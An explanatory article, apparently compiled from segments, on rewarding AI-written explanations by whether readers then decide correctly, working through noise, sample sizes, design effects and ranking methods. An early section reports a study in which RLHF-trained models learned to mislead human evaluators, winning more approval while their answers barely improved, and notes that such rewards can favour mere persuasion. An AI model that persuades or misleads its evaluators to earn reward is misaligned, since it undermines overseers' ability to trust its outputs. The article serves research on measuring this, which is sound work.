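# Rewarding explanations by the decisions people make: noise, sample size and cost

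## What a decision-based reward is and why one decision says little

A language model, an AI system that writes text, can explain why a claim is true, why a scan looks abnormal, or what suggests that a machine wrote an essay. People read these explanations before making decisions. A decision-based reward is a training score for an explanation that depends only on whether people decide correctly after reading it. Developers more often train on preference ratings, in which a person says which of two explanations they like better or how good they find one.

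Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran the kind of experiment that could supply such a reward. Participants judged whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. One true claim, for example, was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Some participants saw only the claim, while others also read a short explanation from ChatGPT, which gave a verdict and reasons for it. Participants who saw only the claims got 59% right, and those who also read the explanations got 74% right.

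The recipient is the person who reads an explanation and then decides. A case is one item to decide, with a known correct answer. Here, each case is a claim. An explanation system is a model or setting that writes explanations for many cases. Here, it is ChatGPT together with its instructions and the Wikipedia passages it worked from. Its recipient accuracy is the share of recipients' decisions that are correct after they read its explanations, which here is 74%.

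In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output gets a score, and the training procedure shifts the model towards outputs with higher scores. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a second model that imitates people's ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models this way on reading questions and programming problems. Evaluators approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more correct and the evaluators' error rate rose, in one set-up from 42.9% to 58.5%. So people can like an explanation and still decide badly after reading it. On law-school admission questions, however, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the best-liked explanations also led to the most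 correct answers. Scoring the decisions themselves avoids having to guess whether the explanations people like also help them decide well.

### The reward written out

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) builds a decision problem from a state of the world the person does not know, a signal that carries information about that state, a set of possible actions, and a scoring rule that assigns a number to each pair of action and state. For the Neptune claim, the state is whether the claim is true, the signal is the claim plus the explanation, the actions are "true" and "false", and the scoring rule gives a score of 1 when the action matches the state.

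Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a training objective. Take a case x with correct answer y. The policy, which is reinforcement learning's name for the model in training, writes an explanation e. A recipient from some population reads x and e and chooses an action a. The reward is

r = 1 if a = y, and r = 0 otherwise.

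If a random member of the population decides case x correctly with probability p(x, e) after reading explanation e, the expected reward for e is 1 · p(x, e) + 0 · (1 − p(x, e)) = p(x, e). The policy's recipient accuracy is the average of p(x, e) over the cases and the explanations it writes for them. A model that maximises its expected reward therefore maximises recipient accuracy.

The population is one of two choices behind the averages that change what the reward favours. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry to high-school graduates, who could follow an argument about the answer but mostly could not work it out themselves. Explanations that help these readers may not help a physicist or a child.

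Whoever builds the reward has to choose the mix of cases, as well as the population, before collecting any decisions. Palod and colleagues made the AI's answer wrong in exactly half of their problems, so a reader who accepted every answer would score 50%. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had readers check facts that an AI had extracted from articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong, so the same reader would score about 70%. In the fact-checking experiment, ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims and its readers were right on 74%, so the readers would have done better by accepting every verdict. A decision-based reward can therefore favour explanations that merely persuade when the AI is right more often than its readers, but persuasion alone earns nothing when the AI is right half the time. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative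 LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations of varying persuasiveness raised people's reliance on the AI's predictions without a meaningful gain in average accuracy.

Two other rewards are easy to confuse with this one. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, reward a text by the logarithm of the probability that a reader of the text assigns to the right answer. They note that rewards from real decisions are hard to obtain, so they train on existing question-and-answer pairs instead. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, reward a model for pointing out information that would improve the best possible decision, which they estimate from data. Their reward doesn't use people's actual choices, so it avoids the noise described below but cannot reflect that people overlook or misread the information.

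### How much a single decision varies

Because r is either 0 or 1, r² is the same number as r, and its average is also p. The variance of r, the average of r² minus the square of the average of r, is therefore p − p², or

Var(r) = p(1 − p).

At a recipient accuracy of 60%, the variance of the reward from one decision is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the standard deviation is √0.24 ≈ 0.49, or 49 percentage points. The standard deviation changes little over the range of accuracies in most of these studies, from 50 points at 50% accuracy to 46 at 70%. It falls much further only when nearly everyone is right, to 30 points at 90%.

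Palod and colleagues compared giving people no explanation with giving them the model's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or an argument for and against it. Recipient accuracy ranged from 53.8% with no explanation to 60.4% with the best ones, and the four kinds of explanation differed from one another by at most about four points. Each figure comes from around 200 decisions, with 25 people judging 8 problems each. The 6.6-point gap between best and worst is therefore only about 1.3 times its standard error, so even this ordering could easily be due to chance.

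Some gaps are much larger, and a modest number of decisions is enough to detect them. In the fact-checking experiment, readers were right 87% of the time when ChatGPT's explanation reached the correct verdict and 35% of the time when it did not. Two decent explanations are harder to tell apart, and such comparisons become more common as a model improves during training.

Suppose one explanation of the Neptune claim would lead 65% of recipients to the right answer, another would lead 60%, and we show each to one person. The better explanation wins if its reader is right and the other reader is wrong, which happens 0.65 × 0.40 = 26% of the time. It loses 0.35 × 0.60 = 21% of the time. In the remaining 53%, both readers are right or both are wrong, so the test is a tie. If we break ties with a coin flip, we pick the better explanation 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if we chose by coin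 flip alone.

Using four readers per explanation helps less than one might hope. The better explanation then gets more correct decisions than the other about 42% of the time, fewer about 30% of the time, and the same number 28% of the time. If a coin flip settles the ties, the better explanation wins about 56% of the time. The noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of decisions, so the average of four decisions still has a standard deviation of about 24 points, against a true difference of 5.

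### Recipient, case, explanation, chance

A decision can come out right or wrong for four kinds of reason, and only one of them is about the explanation.

Recipients differ in what they know and how carefully they read, but these differences can be hard to see in data. In the fact-checking experiment, participants who read explanations averaged 74%, and their individual scores had a standard deviation of 9 points. Each person judged only 20 claims, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points even if all the readers were equally good. The spread is therefore no evidence that they differed, though 16 people are too few to rule it out. The effect of a recipient's knowledge is clearer on individual problems. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time on problems they said they could solve at once,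 and 46.7% of the time on problems they said they could not solve.

Cases differ greatly in how often people decide correctly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered 30 two-choice questions, and accuracy ranged from 19% on one question to 88% on another. Half of the questions fell between 38% and 58%. An explanation shown with the 88% question would look far better than one shown with the 19% question, regardless of their content.

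The explanation is the part the reward is meant to measure. It can add information, point to the right detail or mislead.

The rest is chance. The same person, given the same claim and explanation, might answer differently on another day because they guess, skim, or waver before settling on "true". Luck also affects the outcome. Hullman and colleagues give the example of someone who takes an umbrella after a sensible reading of the weather forecast. That person has decided well even if it doesn't rain, and they would score the decision against the best response to the available information. A reward that compares the action with the outcome does not do this. If a recipient's information supports "true" with 70% probability, a perfect reader who says "true" still gets a reward of 0 three times in ten.

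An invented example shows how the four add up. Suppose half of the claims are easy, with 80% of recipients right, and half are hard, with 40% right. Overall accuracy is 60% and the variance of one decision is 0.24, as before. Each kind of claim is 20 points from the average, so differences between cases account for 0.2² = 0.04 of that variance. Suppose also that every claim has two explanations whose accuracies are 5 points apart, 2.5 on either side of the claim's average. Differences between explanations then account for 0.025² = 0.000625, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the total. The rest, a little under 0.20, comes from chance and any differences between recipients. The share due to real differences between explanations is the reward reliability, and for single decisions it can be this small even when the better explanation is worth having.

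Preference ratings have some of the same noise. Raters differ from one another, as recipients do, and each rater is inconsistent from one moment to the next. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), human raters of explanations disagreed with each other substantially more than language models rating the same texts did. But when someone compares two explanations of one case side by side, the difficulty of the case and the rater's general generosity affect both, so they largely cancel. They don't cancel when someone scores one explanation on its own. Luck in the outcome doesn't affect preference ratings either, since a rater who prefers one explanation does not have to be right about anything.

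That makes a rating steadier, but not necessarily a better measure of quality. In the same recommender study, people gave higher ratings to longer explanations (a rank correlation of 0.46) and to ones that were harder to read. These are real differences between explanations, so they count as signal in a preference rating, but the rating doesn't measure whether they help anyone decide.

### One explanation, or a system that writes them

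The question "How good is this explanation?" can mean two things, and measuring them takes very different amounts of data. One is p(x, e) for one explanation of one case, such as how often people judge the Neptune claim correctly after reading this particular paragraph. The other is the recipient accuracy of an explanation system over many cases.

Each person can usually contribute only one decision about an explanation, because a second judgement of the Neptune claim would not be independent of the first. Wen and colleagues let each evaluator see a question only once, since a second encounter might make the evaluator better at it. A hundred decisions about one explanation therefore take a hundred people. Comparing it with a rival explanation takes another hundred, because the first group has already seen the claim. This means that no one can judge the two explanations side by side, as people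 do to make preference ratings steadier.

To evaluate a system, one person can judge many cases in a row. The fact-checking experiment got 320 decisions per condition from 16 people who judged 20 claims each. These give somewhat less information than 320 decisions by 320 people, because answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. The design effect measures this loss as the factor by which such repetition raises the number of decisions needed. Collecting decisions this way still costs far less, and because they are spread over many claims, no single easy or hard claim dominates the result.

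To train their model, Shu and colleagues collected decisions from volunteers who read short social-media posts, each with a list of hints, and judged whether a person or an AI had written the post. Nobody saw the same post twice. The volunteers were right in 51.3% of 21,263 decisions, with a standard error of about a third of a percentage point, or somewhat more after allowing for the same people and posts recurring. But each pairing of a post with a set of hints received only 3.9 decisions on average, which gives its score a standard error of about 25 points. The data therefore measure average accuracy very well but provide almost no information about whether one set of hints was better than another for the same post.

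Reinforcement learning falls between the two because it aims to make the system accurate but rewards individual explanations, and the model writes new ones at every step. In Shu and colleagues' training procedure, the model writes eight candidate explanations for a post and learns from how their scores compare. At a hundred human decisions per candidate, one pass over one post would take 800 people who had never seen it. Partly for this reason, they instead score the candidates with a model fitted to the recorded decisions.

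## How many decisions it takes to compare two explanations

How many decisions it takes to tell two explanations apart depends mostly on the gap between their accuracies. Suppose that recipients decide correctly with probability p₁ after reading one explanation and p₂ after reading the other, and that n different people read each. The gap between the two observed accuracies is p₂ − p₁ on average, but it varies by chance with a standard error of

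SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

Each term in the square brackets is the variance of a single decision under one of the two explanations. We add them because chance affects the two groups of readers separately.

By the usual convention, a researcher declares a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. Two equally good explanations will cross that line 5% of the time, which is the two-sided error rate. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if the difference is real. For 80% power, the true gap has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the line, because a normally distributed quantity lands above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. The true gap must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives

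n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

For accuracies of 60% and 65%, the term in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.2275 = 0.4675 and the squared gap is 0.0025. Their ratio is 187, so the comparison needs 7.85 × 187, or about 1,470, decisions for each explanation.

| Accuracies | Gap | Decisions per explanation | Both explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 20 points | 80 | 160 |
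| 60% and 70% | 10 points | 350 | 700 |
| 60% and 65% | 5 points | 1,470 | 2,940 |
| 60% and 62% | 2 points | 9,330 | 18,660 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of decisions needed, because the formula divides by the gap squared. Raising the power from 80% to 90% adds only about a third, and lowering the error rate from 5% to 1%, as researchers often do when they test several hypotheses at once, adds only about half.

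Comparing two explanations of the same case requires a new reader for each decision, so showing that one paragraph about Neptune beats another by 5 points would take almost 3,000 people. Comparing two explanation systems takes fewer people, but it takes more decisions than the table lists, for reasons explained below.

### How far explanations move accuracy

The difference a study should be designed to detect depends on what the comparison group sees. In the fact-checking experiment, people who read ChatGPT's explanations scored 15 points higher than people who got no help, but some of that gain must come from the verdict rather than the reasons for it. When everyone sees the AI's answer and only some people also see an explanation, the explanation often adds little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants saw the AI's prediction first and an explanation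 afterwards. Their accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the prediction was wrong and went from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found that AI assistance raised people's accuracy in all six groups, but the four groups that saw explanations did not do noticeably better than the two control groups. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), adding an explanation to the AI's prediction made no detectable difference either. How accurate the AI happened to be for each participant accounted for 28% of the variance in participants' accuracy.

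Some studies do find that explanations help. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) had people inspect 200 product images with an AI's help. Those who were shown explanations did better than those who weren't, without taking longer per image (4.5 seconds against 4.6). In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), showing people similar past examples helped, but showing them which features drove the prediction made them follow the AI more often even when it was wrong.

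Training by decisions requires comparing explanations with one another, and the size of the gap between them varies a lot. In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024), people tried to guess a text classifier's predictions using one of three methods for showing which words had influenced it. The best method beat the other two by only 2.9 points. Two 2026 trials of models trained specifically to support decisions found much larger gaps. The table lists these results with the number of independent decisions per condition that the formula gives for a gap of each size.

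| Comparison | Recipient accuracy | Decisions per condition |
|---|---|---|
| No help against ChatGPT's explanations, checking claims | 59% and 74% | 150 |
| No hint against trained hints, judging toxicity (Guo and colleagues) | 49.8% and 60.9% | 310 |
| Next-best training method against training on human decisions, spotting AI text (Shu and colleagues) | 55.1% and 63.7% | 510 |
| No explanation against the best kind, exam problems (Palod and colleagues) | 53.8% and 60.4% | 880 |
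| One word-highlighting method against another | 2.9 points apart | 4,400, if accuracy is near 60% |

The larger gaps are probably too optimistic to plan around. Experiments that worked are more likely to be published, and a training method that already helps people will produce smaller gaps from one version to the next. Five points seems a reasonable gap to plan for between two decent systems, and two or three between successive versions of one system, though nobody has directly measured the gap between versions.

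Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, are of limited help here. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) found that people working with an AI do worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, which doesn't show whether one explanation is better than another. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) lists 98 effect sizes from experiments that gave people feedback, but they come from only ten studies. One study of beer reviews, Amazon reviews and law-school admission questions supplies 36 of the effect sizes.

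### What published studies can detect

Experiments on AI explanations often recruit between 100 and 300 people. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) had 249 participants and found no obvious benefit from explanations in a logical reasoning task. Samples of this size often follow from a convention about effect sizes. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual outcomes, and researchers call 0.5 a medium effect. Putting d = 0.5 into the sample-size formula gives about 63 people per condition, whatever the study measures.

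For a single right-or-wrong decision at 60% accuracy, the standard deviation is 49 points, so a medium effect is a gap of almost 25 points. The gaps in the table above are all much smaller. If each person's score is the average of eight decisions, the standard deviation falls to about 17 points and a medium effect is a gap of about 9. The smallest difference a study can detect therefore depends on the number of decisions per person as well as the number of people.

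Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had people approve or reject loan applications with no AI, with an AI's prediction, or with the prediction and one of four kinds of explanation. They assumed an effect of d = 0.25, which they called medium, and set the error rate at 1% because they were testing five hypotheses. They calculated that they needed 286 people and recruited 288. That calculation counts each person as one observation. For a single decision, d = 0.25 means a gap of about 12 percentage points.

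Each condition ended up with 48 people who made eight decisions each, or 384 decisions. Two kinds of explanation looked helpful. Showing how much each attribute of the application had contributed to the prediction raised the log-odds of a correct decision, log(p/(1 − p)), by 0.34, and showing what would have had to be different for another verdict raised them by 0.39. From a starting accuracy of 60%, these increases would lead to 68% and 69%. The standard errors were 0.16 and the p-values 0.035 and 0.015, so neither result was significant at the 1% level. With standard errors this large, a real improvement of 8 points would be significant at that level only about one time in three. The study is therefore weak evidence that explanations fail to help, and it may well have missed a worthwhile effect.

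Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, started instead from the size of the gap they wanted to detect. They studied economic games in which ChatGPT could make a player's decisions, and although the experiment involved no explanations, the same planning applies. In their simulations, detecting effects of 5 percentage points with 90% power took about 500 people per treatment after correcting for eight tests. Even that number relies on each person making several decisions, because their main outcome was an index that averaged a person's choices across the games, with a standard deviation of 17 to 20 points. With one right-or-wrong decision per person, the formula gives almost 2,000 people per condition to detect a difference between 60% and 65% with 90% power, before any correction for multiple tests.

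### When the sample is too small

Suppose the true accuracies are 60% and 65%, and an experimenter collects 100 independent decisions for each explanation. The standard error of the gap is 6.8 points, so only an observed gap of more than 13.4 points counts as significant. That happens about 11% of the time. Every significant gap is at least 2.7 times the size of the true gap of 5 points, and the average one is almost 17 points. In about 3% of the significant results, the worse explanation scores higher. If the experimenter ignores significance and keeps whichever explanation scored higher, they keep the worse one about 23% of the time.

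Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) alerted researchers in language technology to these two errors, exaggerated size and wrong sign, in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They estimated that only 46% of the improvements reported on one popular set of benchmarks came from comparisons with adequate power. They also judged the typical study with human raters too small to detect the modest differences between models that researchers often look for.

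*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found the same problem in evaluations of machine-written summaries. The chance of detecting a gap of 1 to 2 points between systems was about 20% with 100 summaries and about 50% with 500. Recent studies typically used 50 to 100. The gaps are in a score for how many of a reference summary's words a system reproduces, so these numbers don't transfer to decisions. In both settings, though, detecting a gap of a point or two takes far more data than people usually collect.

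### Repeated decisions by the same person

A person who is good at spotting machine-written text will be right more often than others on every text, so their decisions resemble one another. Suppose each recipient makes m decisions, each with variance σ², and any two decisions by the same recipient have correlation r. The variance of that recipient's average is the sum of m variances σ² and m(m − 1) covariances rσ², divided by m². This simplifies to

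(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

If decisions were independent, the variance would be σ²/m, so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r. The correlation r is also the share of a decision's variance that comes from lasting differences between people. At an average accuracy of 60%, people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 11 points if r = 0.05 and about 15 points if r = 0.1.

Here is what happens to the comparison of 60% with 65% when r is 0.1 and each person sees explanations from one system only.

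| Decisions per person | Design effect | Decisions per system | People per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,470 | 1,470 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2,060 | 410 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2,790 | 280 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 4,260 | 210 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 8,670 | 170 |

Going from one decision per person to ten cuts the number of people needed by four fifths. Going from 20 to 50 doubles the total number of decisions but reduces the number of people by only 40 per system. The study needs at least 1,470 × 0.1 = 147 people per system, however many decisions each person makes.

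*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) shows the same thing for ratings of summaries. Its simulations held the number of judgements fixed, with 100 documents and three judgements per summary, and varied the number of raters between 3 and 75. Power dropped sharply when only a few raters made all the judgements.

Treating repeated decisions as independent also produces false discoveries. If the true design effect is 3, the real standard error is 1.7 times the one the researcher calculates. When two systems are equally good, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% then gives a false positive about 26% of the time.

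### The design effect in two 2026 trials

The trials by Shu and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues are large enough to give an idea of the design effect in practice. Neither paper reports a design effect, so the figures here are rough estimates calculated from the published intervals.

Shu and colleagues tested their trained explanations on 230 people, who made 2,488 decisions. The estimated accuracy was 63.7%, with a 95% interval of about ±3.2 points. If the decisions had been independent, the interval would have been 1.96 × √(0.637 × 0.363 / 2,488), or ±1.9 points. The variance was therefore about 2.9 times what independent decisions would give. In Guo and colleagues' study, 232 people made seven decisions in each condition, for a total of 1,624. The interval was about ±4.2 points, compared with ±2.4 for independent decisions, so the variance was about 3.1 times as large.

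These factors of 3 describe how precisely each trial measured accuracy in one condition, and they may not apply to the gap between two conditions. Each of Guo and colleagues' participants went through all four conditions, so differences in baseline ability largely cancel out of the gap. The benefit of the trained hints over no hints was 0.45 in log-odds, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.61. That implies a standard error of 0.08, compared with 0.07 for independent decisions, so the design effect is only about 1.3.

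In Shu and colleagues' trial, each person saw explanations from only one system. The best system led the next-best by 0.357 in log-odds (p = 0.001), which implies a standard error of about 0.11. If the decisions were independent, the standard error would be 0.066, so the design effect is still about 2.7.

Detecting a 5-point gap would therefore probably take about 4,000 decisions per system if a separate group sees each system's explanations, as in Shu and colleagues' design, or about 1,900 if everyone sees explanations from both systems. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because they rest on two trials and on published p-values rounded to three decimals.

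### A model for people and cases together

The design effect formula handles repeated decisions by the same people but not, at the same time, repeated decisions on the same cases. Both trials therefore used a mixed-effects logistic model. In its simplest form it says that a recipient decides correctly with probability p, where

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β_system + u_person + u_case.

Here β₀ sets the accuracy with the reference system, and β_system is how much another system raises or lowers it, which is the quantity the researcher wants. The terms u_person and u_case stand for a person's skill and a case's easiness. A person with u_person = 0.5 would be right 71% of the time when an average person would be right 60% of the time. The model assumes that these values come from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates how wide those distributions are, instead of estimating each value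 freely. When one person gets 18 out of 20 right, the model attributes much of that to the person, so those decisions count for less than 20 decisions by different people.

Shu and colleagues add the position of each decision in the sequence to their model, because people may get better with practice. The log-odds of a correct decision rose by 0.009 per decision, or about 4 points of accuracy between a person's first decision and their twenty-first. They also let the effect of a system differ between human-written and AI-written texts, since an explanation that pushes everyone towards answering "human" raises accuracy on human-written texts and lowers it on AI-written ones. These adjustments reduced the gap between the two best systems from 10.3 points (raw accuracies of 65.6% and 55.3%) to 8.6.

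Guo and colleagues found no practice effect, but their model lets the effect of each kind of hint vary from person to person. Accuracy without hints varied little between people, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in log-odds, or about 2 percentage points. The benefit from the trained hints varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.46, or about 11 points. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill but not in how much the hints help them, and averaging out those remaining differences requires more people.

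### Why more people cannot replace more cases

The gap between two explanation systems varies from case to case. When one system gets the verdict right and the other gets it wrong, their accuracies can differ by about 50 points, as in the fact-checking experiment. If this happens on 15% of claims, that alone gives the gap a standard deviation of about 20 points across claims.

Call this standard deviation τ and the number of cases K. If infinitely many people judged every case, we would know the gap on each case exactly. The average gap over the K cases would still differ from the average over all the cases the systems might meet, with a standard error of τ/√K. For 20 cases and τ = 20 points, the standard error is 4.5 points, almost as large as a 5-point gap between the systems.

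Adding up both sources of error, the variance of the observed gap is roughly

τ²/K + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n,

if each decision comes from a different person and the decisions spread evenly over the cases. More people make the second term smaller and leave the first as it is. With τ = 20 points and a true gap of 5, no number of people gives 80% power on fewer than about 125 cases. With 150 cases it takes about 9,000 decisions per system, with 200 about 3,900, and with 500 about 2,000. Beyond that, the requirement slowly approaches the 1,470 of the original formula.

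Shu and colleagues used 678 texts, so the choice of texts adds less than a point to the standard error even if τ is 20 points. Cau and Spano's participants each made eight scored decisions. If 288 people all judged the same eight loan applications, the choice of applications alone would give a standard error of about 7 points at the same τ, and recruiting 2,880 people would not reduce it.

The usual statistical models can hide this problem. The regression in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* has a random effect for participants but none for cases, so its significance tests apply only to new people judging the same cases. The models in Shu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues include one for cases, but it captures only how hard each case is. Guo and colleagues' model assumes a system's advantage in log-odds is the same on every case, and Shu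 and colleagues' model lets it differ only between human-written and AI-written texts. A researcher with few cases should also let the advantage vary from case to case, or the interval for the gap will be too narrow.

### Planning by simulation

Once people and cases both matter, no short formula covers every design. Card and colleagues recommend simulating the experiment instead. For comparing two explanation systems, the procedure looks like this:

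1. Choose a design, such as 200 people per system, 10 decisions each and 300 cases, and choose the gap the study should detect.
2. Invent the data. Draw a skill for each person, a difficulty for each case and a gap between the systems for each case from normal distributions. Compute the probability that each person decides each case correctly, and draw a right or wrong decision with that probability.
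3. Analyse the invented data with exactly the model the real study will use, and note whether the result is significant and favours the better system.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The share of runs that succeed is the power.

Counting only the simulation runs with the correct sign matters for small studies, because some of their significant results point the wrong way. If the power is too low, the planner changes the number of people, decisions or cases and runs the simulation again. This shows whether extra money is better spent on people or on cases.

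The simulation's accuracy depends on the spreads it uses. Guo and colleagues' estimates are a reasonable start. They put the spread in case difficulty at 0.48 in log-odds and the spread in how much people benefit at 0.46. Neither trial published how much the gap varies from case to case, so the planner has to estimate it from a pilot study or try several values, say 5, 10 and 20 points. Card and colleagues recommend computing power for a range of assumptions in any case. They also warn against calculating a finished study's power from the effect it observed, because that effect is noisy.

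*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for documenting experiments in which people evaluate machine-written text, has a question about the sample of outputs that calls for the result of a power calculation and a link to the script that produced it. The number of evaluators is entered separately as a single integer. For a decision experiment, the power calculation would have to cover both outputs and evaluators, along with the assumed spreads and the smallest gap, in percentage points, that the study could detect.

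## Ranking many explanations on a fixed budget

A language model can write 20 explanations of the Neptune claim in seconds, and someone has to choose which one to use. If 1,000 people are available, each explanation can have 50 readers who have never seen the claim. The obvious method is to keep the explanation with the highest observed accuracy.

If all 20 explanations would lead 60% of recipients to the right answer, their observed accuracies differ only by chance. With 50 recipients per explanation, each accuracy has a standard error of √(0.24/50), or 6.9 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest observed accuracy averages 60 + 1.87 × 6.9 ≈ 73%, and the lowest averages 47%. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates, and with 100 equally good explanations the top one would average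 77%.

Real explanations differ somewhat, so in a second example the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points around 60%. The variance of the observed accuracies is the real variance plus the chance variance, 0.04² + 0.0048 = 0.0064, so their standard deviation is 8 points. The winner's observed accuracy now averages 75%, which is 15 points above the mean. Only a quarter of the variance (0.0016 of 0.0064) is real, so on average only a quarter of that lead is real, and the winner's true accuracy is about 64%. The most accurate of the 20 explanations has a true accuracy of about 67.5%. Picking the winner therefore gets about half of the available improvement, and the winner's observed accuracy is about 11 points higher than its true accuracy.

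### Shrinking each estimate towards the mean

Since we know roughly how much of the spread is luck, we can remove it from each score. The usual estimate for an explanation with observed accuracy x is

m + B(x − m), where B = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here m is the group's average accuracy, τ² is the variance of the true accuracies, and s² is the chance variance of one observed accuracy, p(1 − p)/n. B is the reward reliability of an average over n decisions, so this adjustment, called shrinkage, moves a noisy score most of the way to the group mean and hardly moves a precise one.

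In the example, s² is 0.24/50 = 0.0048. We can estimate τ² by subtracting s² from the observed variance of the 20 scores, which gives 0.0064 − 0.0048 = 0.0016. B is then 0.25, and the explanation that scored 75% gets an estimate of 60 + 0.25 × 15, or about 64%.

When every candidate has the same number of decisions, shrinkage changes the estimates but not their order. When the number of decisions differs, shrinkage can change which explanation ranks first. Suppose one explanation gets 15 out of 20 decisions right (75%) and another gets 136 out of 200 (68%). The first has the higher raw score, but with the same m and τ, it shrinks to 61.8% and the second to 64.6%, so the second is the better choice.

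τ² is hard to estimate from 20 scores. A variance estimated from that many has an error of about a third of its size, so the observed variance of 0.0064 could easily have been 0.0043 or 0.0085. The first would make the estimate of τ² negative, which people treat as zero, and the second would make it more than twice the true value. A developer who has tested 20 explanations on each of 100 claims can pool the estimates of τ² and reduce this error tenfold.

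### Checking the winner with fresh decisions

Shrinkage relies on a model of how the true accuracies vary, but a developer can avoid needing one by collecting new decisions on the winner alone. The luck that made it win doesn't affect the new readers, so their accuracy is an unbiased estimate of the winner's true accuracy, as long as the developer leaves the old decisions out of the average.

These decisions have to come out of the 1,000. If the developer uses 500 to choose an explanation and 500 to check it, each candidate gets 25 decisions in the first stage, and the chosen explanation's true accuracy drops from about 63.7% to 62.8%. The developer also gets an unbiased estimate of that accuracy, with a standard error of about 2 points. The check seems worthwhile if anyone is going to quote the estimate, but not if the explanation simply goes into use.

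Significance testing has a similar problem with luck. Suppose the current explanation is known to give 60% accuracy, and we test whether each of the 20 candidates differs from it. With 50 decisions per candidate, the upper threshold for significance is 73.6%, the usual 1.96 standard errors above 60%. If all 20 candidates really give 60% accuracy, there is about a 40% chance that at least one scores above that threshold.

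The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the error rate by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which raises the cutoff from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors, or 81% accuracy. An explanation that is truly 10 points better than the current one would pass only about 5% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and declares the first k results significant. On average, at most 5% of the results declared significant are false.

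Both corrections matter for claims such as "this explanation is better than the old one", but they matter much less for choosing which explanation to use. If someone has to use one of the 20 explanations and they all cost the same, they should use the one with the highest shrunk estimate, whether or not it is significant.

### Spending the decisions unequally

Giving every candidate 50 decisions is wasteful, because some already look poor after 10 or 20. The mathematics for doing better comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player faces several slot machines (arms) with unknown average payouts and chooses which to pull next. Here, each explanation is an arm and each decision is a pull.

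Successive halving, which Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, analyse under the name Sequential Halving, works like this for K candidates and a budget of T decisions:

1. Divide the budget equally between the log₂K rounds, rounding the number of rounds up.
2. In each round, divide that round's decisions equally among the remaining candidates.
3. Drop the half with the lowest observed accuracy.
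4. Repeat until one candidate is left.

With 20 candidates and 1,000 decisions, there are five rounds of 200. Each candidate gets 10 decisions in the first round, then the best ten get 20 each, the best five 40, the best three 66 and the best two 100. The two finalists end up with 236 decisions each, instead of the 50 they would get from an equal split. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) applies the same idea to choosing settings for machine-learning models, stopping training early for the unpromising ones.

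Successive Rejects, which Audibert and Bubeck proposed in 2010, is more cautious and drops one candidate at a time:

1. Compute L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.
2. In phase k, collect decisions until every remaining candidate has (T − K) / [L × (K + 1 − k)] of them, rounded up.
3. Drop the candidate with the lowest observed accuracy.
4. After K − 1 phases, keep the one that is left.

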